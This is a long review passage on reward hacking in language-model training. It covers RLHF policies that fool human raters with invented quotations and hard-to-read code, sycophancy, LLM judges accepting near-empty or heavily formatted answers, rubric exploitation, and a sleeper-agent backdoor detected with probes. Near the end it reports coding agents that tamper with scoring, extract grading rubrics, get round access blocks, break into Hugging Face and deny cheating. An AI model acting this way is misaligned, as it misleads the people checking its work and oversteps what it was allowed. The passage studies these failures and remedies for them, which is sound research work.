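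Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy with two reward models. The *task-specific* one learned to imitate verdicts that people in an earlier study had given, without a time limit, on similar answers and arguments. The *general* one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated one. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with real raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

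The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions, no rater saw a question twice, and the raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

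| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses these results, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general reward. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task. The rates therefore rose because of how the policy presented its wrong answers, not because it got different questions wrong.

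With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. If correctness stayed level, the changes in approval and error imply that about two-thirds of the extra errors were wrong answers the raters accepted and the other third were right answers they rejected. The policy's correct answers therefore seem to have become less convincing. On the programming task, almost all the extra errors were wrong programs that raters accepted.

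The raters kept trying. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters got worse in every setting, so a few gullible people could not have produced the result. With only ten programmers, though, the statistical evidence for the programming comparison is borderline (p = 0.049).

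In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded the policies for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. On the reading task, the control policy often gave the right answer with a poor argument, and many raters marked themselves as unsure.

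### What the policies learned to do

The reading policy invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Training made it much more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The policy also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, which could mislead even raters who looked them up.

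Training also removed some errors that raters had noticed. The starting policy might begin by defending option A and finish by defending option B, but the trained policy defended the same option throughout. Its fallacies also became subtler, such as one false step in a chain of reasonable-looking inferences.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the starting policy's program. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. These programs also contained fewer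 of the possible faults that raters looked for first, such as an index that might run past the end of a list.

Some of this programming result follows from the experiment's design. The researchers observed how raters check programs, rewarded the policy for passing checks of that kind, and then had raters check the programs in the same way. The policy had not seen the raters' own tests, so it did not simply memorise them, but a program optimised to pass two easy tests will probably pass other easy tests. The loss of readability is more surprising, because the policy was not rewarded for it.

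### Intended and unintended misleading

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found *U-Sophistry*, with U for unintended. Most earlier experiments had studied what they call *I-Sophistry*, in which researchers make a model misleading on purpose. The researchers told the model in its prompt to deceive people, fine-tuned it on bad behaviour, or designed rewards to be hacked. A sceptic could object that such models mislead only because researchers made them do so.

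The distinction matters for detection. One of the deliberately built models was a *sleeper agent*, trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic detected this behaviour with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations when the model's answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" was "yes" and when it was "no", and used the difference as a detector. It separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.) Wen and colleagues tried a more flexible version on their own programming policy, and even its best result over many settings was little better than guessing.

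They did not establish why, but how the two models were trained suggests an explanation. The sleeper agent had learned two modes of behaviour and a trigger for switching between them, so its activations probably differ sharply between the modes. The RLHF policy had no such trigger. It wrote every program in the same way, aiming to pass simple tests, and some of its programs happened to be wrong. It may not have represented which ones were wrong, in which case a probe could not detect them from its activations. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from an imperfect reward.

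### Did the models see the passages?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the passage. It therefore could not tell real quotations from invented ones, and could only reward arguments for sounding right.

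The policy was also at a disadvantage during training because it saw only the opening of each passage, cut to fit a limit of about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. A policy that ignores the question in this way gets about half the answers right, so correctness had little chance to improve.

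They then repeated the general-reward experiment, giving both models full passages and using a newer policy model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

This rerun changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But they no longer found reward hacking, which they defined as the proxy reward rising while correctness falls. The original result therefore looks fragile, since a different model or prompt was enough to remove it. Their definition, however, excludes cases where the reward rises and correctness stays flat. The rerun also had no human raters, so it cannot show whether the policy's arguments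 became more convincing.

The original researchers' reply, as Chandna and colleagues report it, is that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because truncated text and limited information are realistic features of human evaluation. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information to help them, and that the paper never mentions the choice. (An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. It lists the policy's inputs in the same way, though, so a reader could easily assume that both models had the passage.)

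The reply is more convincing as a defense of hiding the passage from the reward model than of hiding it from the policy. Evaluators often know less than they need to, and it is reasonable to study what happens then. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the passage from the model that has to answer the question. A developer who found that the policy couldn't see the passage in a real training run would fix the problem.

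The programming experiment has a milder version of the problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain the loss of readability even if training put no pressure on the model to confuse raters. But calculating the programming reward involved running the code, so unlike the reading reward, it contained some real information about correctness.

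Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the rater study and retrained only one of the three settings, so the human measurements still stand. The reading experiment remains good evidence that a policy rewarded by an evaluator that cannot check its answers can learn arguments that also fool people who do have the passage. It is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both the policy and the evaluator the information they need. *The Policy Cliff* overstates the result by treating it as an illusion inherent in standard RLHF pipelines.

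The study has other limits besides the truncation. Three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and the researchers did not test how the result changes with more time or more capable raters. They also asked raters only whether an answer was right, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. The policies were small, even for 2024. A stronger policy could fabricate better evidence, but it would also get more answers right, which would leave less room for exploitation.

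### Sycophancy and feedback from users

Research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth, also provides evidence of bias in human verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known study, which Sharma and colleagues released in 2023. They found sycophancy across RLHF-trained models and traced part of it to the training data. In preference data that Anthropic had collected, human raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models trained on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

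A sycophantic answer works only on raters who already hold the belief it flatters, whereas a fabricated quotation, as in the reading experiment, can fool any rater who doesn't look it up. This makes sycophancy easier to detect, because a tester can ask the same question from two opposing points of view. Later research tested models on moral conflicts in a similar way and found that they sided with whichever party was telling the story. No individual user would notice this, since each sees only one of the two answers.

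RLHF can also encourage language that is misleading but not outright false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent, and all four became more common on the paper's Marketplace benchmark. The four measures concern style, so they do not show whether the answers became less accurate.

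Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems, but they attribute it to training on feedback from users rather than from hired annotators. Users are likely to be easier to exploit. Annotators can receive instructions, training and a bonus for accuracy, as the raters in the reading experiment did. Users are anonymous, may spend only a minute on a comparison, and often want a particular answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main ChatGPT models, because the update made the model flatter users so much that it became unreliable.

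The two kinds of feedback overlap, because the general reward model's data comes from Chatbot Arena, which collects preferences from users.

### What a persuasive model can get past people

Newer models can be very persuasive when asked to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy question by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. In the first two, the models moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, about 6 points more than world-championship debaters did. In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6 increased charitable donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

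Most of the models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the debaters largely disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

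Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If raters reacted the same way during training, their verdicts would reward a policy for making more claims, whether or not they were true, and inventing a claim usually takes less work than finding a true one.

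These experiments do not show that training on human approval makes models mislead people. The researchers prompted the models to persuade, using a strategy that earlier work had found effective, so any misleading was closer to the intended kind. The participants gave opinions on public policy, which have no answer key, and earned no bonus for catching errors. Raters with a passage to consult and money at stake might be more careful, although the raters on the reading task had both and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

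A December 2025 study of 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK found that fine-tuning could make very small models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones (University of Oxford, 2025). Training can therefore readily increase persuasiveness when developers aim for it. Wen and colleagues asked whether it also increases when developers aim for correct answers but reward approval. Nobody has yet repeated their rater study with the passages restored.

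When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the models' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers no protection in training, because a rater's verdict enters the data immediately and stays there even if the rater later changes their mind.

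## Language models as judges

Judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, but they accept some answers that no person would. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. The policy stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in answers of fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though it had a reference answer to each question.

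They then paired ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, with questions from five datasets and gave them to several judges. On average, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 67 per cent of the responses, Llama 3 70B 81 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet 12 per cent. Claude accepted a blank space as the answer to 58 per cent of the high-school problems in MATH.

In the Qwen2.5 family, judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters made fewer of these errors than judges of 32 to 72 billion. Asking the 72B judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered its average rate to 51 per cent, but the same change raised the 7B judge's rate from 13 to 40 per cent. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better for maths, lowering the 72B judge's rate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 88 per cent to zero. This may be because a large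 judge that sees the question solves the problem itself and then credits the policy with the solution. On general reasoning problems, though, leaving out the question lowered the rate only from 62 to 50 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more robust 7B judge. They took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judge accepted 0.1 per cent of the near-empty answers on average and 2.9 per cent in the worst case. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1 per cent on average and 11.5 per cent in the worst case. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary examples, while the added sentences mainly helped with the worst case.

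Newer models may be less prone to this flaw. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 per cent of their 471 problems and rejected nearly all the other strings they tried.

### Formatting and clutter

Layout can also sway a judge that has the reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on questions from the HotpotQA dataset with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy rose sharply on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside its training data. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of a sample of 150 SimpleQA answers as correct, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. The model had started using headings, bullet points, bold type and invented sections titled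 "Key context". The judge's mistakes were also consistent. When it graded the same answers five times, it gave at least 95 per cent of them the same grade every time.

Su tested whether formatting alone was responsible by asking GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content. Their judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. This is good evidence of a bias towards formatting, but GPT-4o may also have added some correct facts. Consistent with that possibility, a stronger rewriting model raised the figure to 20 per cent.

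Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. But the problem had appeared in only one run in 16. At that rate, 16 new runs would all be free of the problem about 36 per cent of the time even if the new prompt had no effect.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure at Meta. Gaia2 tests AI agents on a simulated phone. Its verifier compares each agent's actions with a correct sequence, requiring exact matches for details such as email identifiers and using a judge for free text. An agent trained against this verifier learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated template code, which the judge accepted even though the message contained no answer. Adding a general check on the style of messages stopped the exploit. The verifier agrees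 with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 test runs, but those runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier is when an agent trains against it.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Anyone who read these outputs would notice something was wrong. Zhou instead studied wrong answers that look like ordinary work, using a judge that saw no reference answers. Qwen3-4B acted as both policy and judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and graded them from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored at least 0.5. DPO then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds.

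A separate check, to which neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access, compared the final answers to 1,319 test questions with the known solutions. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so the comparison required no judgement. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65 to 91 per cent.

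Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou kept a copy of the original model as a fixed judge. On a sample of 128 questions, the fixed judge's false-positive rate also rose, from 65 to 89 per cent, so the policy's wrong answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

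In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the training algorithm (DPO) but rewarded exact matches with the known solution. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth changed by less than 1 point. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much the same with a different algorithm, GRPO, and with separate judges that stayed fixed. In an example from the paper, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The right total is 41, but a judge almost five times the policy's size accepted the answer.

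Wang paired policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion, 12 pairings in all. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new questions never rose by more than 4 points. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. By the end of training, Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99, 86 and 47 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Size alone did not determine the rate, since a Llama judge of 8 billion parameters accepted 76 per cent and an OLMo judge of 7 billion accepted 89 per cent.

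Wang also trained both policies with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the earlier runs. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this perfect reward, so its flat accuracy under the judges is weaker evidence that the judges were the problem.

### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring answers in a fixed format. Qwen3-4B solves 93 per cent of these problems when it can reason. Lower accuracy allows a larger judge–truth gap. When the policies could reason normally, their accuracy before training was 76 to 88 per cent and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. The gap was small mainly because the policies gave few wrong answers, but in one of these tests the judge still accepted 54 per cent of them.

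This makes the headline figures a poor guide to what happens when a capable model is trained on easy questions. They are more relevant to questions near the limit of a model's ability, where its accuracy is low without artificial restriction.

Zhou's programming experiment is closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with plenty of room to reason, and then judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests determined whether each program was correct. With one program per problem, 27 per cent passed, and the judge overstated the pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose the best of 16, 29 per cent passed, but selection alone increased the overstatement to 59 points. The true pass rate may have risen so little because many of the problems were too hard for the model.

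The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered a great deal. On the same pool of programs, a Llama judge understated the pass rate of the chosen programs by 11 points with strict instructions and overstated it by 72 points with lenient ones.

Self-training does not always inflate the judge's pass rate. Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy stayed level. The other two showed no inflation and no rise in the false-positive rate. A Llama model, which had accepted only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers before training, showed a weaker effect than Qwen.

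### Why a panel of judges shares the error

An obvious precaution is to accept an answer only if several judges from different developers all accept it. Zhou gave answers from the Qwen3-4B policy to judges that were not used to train the policy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
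| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel performed best. Across three runs, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of wrong answers after training.

A panel of judges works well if its members make unrelated mistakes. But without a correct answer to consult, all the judges tend to respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look rough and half look polished, and each of three judges accepts 10 per cent of the rough ones and 90 per cent of the polished ones. Each judge then accepts 50 per cent of wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time. Because they all favour polished answers, they do so 36.5 per cent of the time, which is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2. If training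 then makes every wrong answer polished, the figure rises to 73 per cent.

Zhou proves a general version. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises or stays level as s increases, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, then

E[q₁(s) q₂(s) q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)]

The left side is how often every judge on the panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is how often they all would if their mistakes were unrelated. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Under majority voting, or any other rule where an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer, more plausible wrong answers are still at least as likely to get through. If every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is also almost certain to accept it.

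The proof does not cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program. Shared error also explains only part of the results in the table. If the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, multiplying their separate rates shows that the panel would have accepted 24 per cent of wrong answers before training, compared with the actual 44 per cent, and 47 per cent after training, compared with 55. After training, most of the panel's failure therefore came from how unreliable each judge had become individually.

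Zhou also tried using the unanimous verdict as the training reward. Accuracy did not change, but the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

Judges share errors even when no policy is training against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds stronger correlations between models that are more accurate, come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make their errors more correlated.

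### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the solution itself and reject anything it was unsure about, since a judge that can solve a problem should be able to reject a wrong answer to it. The judge could see the policy's answer, and it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 per cent, with the policy's answer still in the prompt.

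That experiment used only 128 questions, so 1.2 per cent is about one wrong answer. A larger test on all 1,319 questions hid the policy's answer from the judge completely. The false-positive rate was 1.2 per cent before training and 1.0 per cent after, and the judge accepted 97 per cent of right answers. Zhou concludes that the judge could check the answers all along, but that seeing an answer first biased it towards that answer.

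Answering first may not fully explain the judge's advantage. Zhou also replaced the judge's own score with a check of whether two answers matched. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that answered first could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could use 256, so some of the advantage there may have come from extra reasoning.

The new procedure comes with a useful guarantee. Call the policy's answer a and the judge's own answer S. The judge accepts only when S = a. If a is wrong, S must also be wrong for this to happen. So if the judge reaches S without any influence from a, its false-positive rate F can be no higher than its own error rate on those questions:

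F ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy)

Qwen3-4B solves 93 per cent of the problems, which gives a ceiling of about 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because the judge had to make the same mistake as the policy. The judge that Zhou had merely told to solve the problem had a rate of 71.9 per cent, about ten times the ceiling, so it was not working independently.

Zhou next used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. In three runs with Qwen, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Three runs with Gemma as the policy also showed no inflation. The change prevented the exploitation, but accuracy did not improve in either case.

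### Where answering first stops working

The guarantee is of little use if the judge cannot solve the task. On the programming problems, Qwen3-8B overstated the pass rate of the chosen programs by 38 percentage points as an ordinary judge and by 23 points when it answered first. For the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B, answering first increased the overstatement from 59 to 64 points.

The guarantee also holds only on average. When the judge gets a question wrong, it will accept the same wrong answer from the policy and reject the right one. If the policy and judge tend to make the same mistakes, the false-positive rate can approach the ceiling, and further training may teach the policy to copy the judge's errors.

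Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, saw signs of this in a small experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two guided the next round. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a widely used set-up. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

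One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With the ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored well but were wrong. A typical one merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to solve the task first, the count fell to zero in both runs.

On another task, reading durations from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. Making the judge answer first increased the number of bad programs in the two runs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

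Gozel recommends asking the judge to attempt a task several times beforehand, to see whether it can solve it. Opus solved the interval task only once in three tries, so its success in the experiment may have been partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it when it acted as an ordinary judge. The test costs pennies, but the evidence for it comes from just two tasks with two runs each.

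Developers do not seem to have adopted the remedy. Gozel examined 24 relevant judge set-ups in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the policy's answer in view, which failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they come from the same prompt.

A judge can sometimes also catch an error without solving the whole problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives as examples wrong units and a single bad step in a proof. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own does not benefit from such checks.

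### Open-ended answers and rubrics

Medical advice rarely has a single correct wording, so a judge cannot settle on one answer and look for an exact match. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that judges that reason before giving a verdict train better policies than judges that don't. But with enough training, a policy as small as Llama 3.1 8B still learned patterns that fooled the much stronger judges gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

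Another approach is to give the judge a rubric for each question, with a weight for each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

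Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited on 300 test questions. They define the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject the same 39, the rate is 39 per cent.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
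|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates do not directly measure how much reward hacking occurs. A judge that makes random errors will newly credit some criteria by accident at every check, even if the policy has stopped changing. Once a policy stops improving, these accidents make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate can rise without any new exploit.

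Other evidence still supports the main conclusion. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy improved until the end.

The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted something related to the criterion but not what the criterion asked for.

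Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In every run, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judges' own scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer could not have used them to decide when to stop.

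Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves things out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent. Training had raised completeness by about 1 point on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

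The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 9 per cent for being accurate or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer could mislead. But the panel also consists of language models, and its overall preferences could have their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues found that its verdicts on individual criteria matched those of human experts about as closely as the experts' verdicts matched one another, but that comparison did not cover its preferences between whole answers.

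## Tests, scoring code and proof checkers

A confident tone or tidy layout doesn't affect a unit test, so automatic checks avoid many of the errors that raters and judges make. But a test only establishes that a condition holds. Developers choose a condition that a program will meet if it does the task, but a program that doesn't do the task may meet it too.

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the tests try it on 34 random lists. A program with an accidental bug that affects one list in ten passes all 34 tests only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³⁴), so the tests are good at catching accidental bugs. But a program that stores the 34 expected outputs passes every time. Adding more tests doesn't help if the policy can find out what they are. Testing on lists the policy has never seen would expose a program that only stores outputs.

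### Passing without doing the task

Storing the expected outputs is an example of special-casing, where a program handles the tested inputs separately instead of solving the general problem. An agent can also tamper with the test files or the scoring code, which coding agents can often access because they run in the same computing environment as the software that checks them. Or an agent can find the answer elsewhere, such as in a published solution. More thorough tests won't catch this, because the answer is correct.

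Looking up answers can account for much of a score. In a June 2026 review cited by Rogero, the coding-tool company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. An auditor model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known fix rather than working one out. That figure depends on the auditor's accuracy, but even half of it would seriously distort a comparison between models. Blocking access only partly solves the problem. When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

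Agents sometimes target the scoring process itself. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the evaluation in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often using elaborate methods to extract the grading rubric from the testing software. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

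Models behave this way even when they understand the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Instructions made little difference. In METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. All the rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences between prompts may well be due to chance.

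*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared three ways to detect it: unit tests the agent had not seen, a judge that looked for cheating, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the unseen tests added very little. One likely reason is that cheating programs and honest programs with bugs both fail unseen tests, so the tests cannot tell them apart. Other researchers plant a known loophole in a task so that software can record whether an agent uses it. This measures exploitation exactly, but only for loopholes the researchers thought to plant.

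It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often, and Rogero finds the evidence mixed. Cursor reports that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on ImpossibleBench show the same trend, except for Claude models, while results on another benchmark, SpecBench, show the opposite. Task difficulty may matter more than capability. In one study, models that did not cheat on the standard version of a task sometimes did on harder versions. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

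The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and for attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Both were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case.

### Tests that reject correct work

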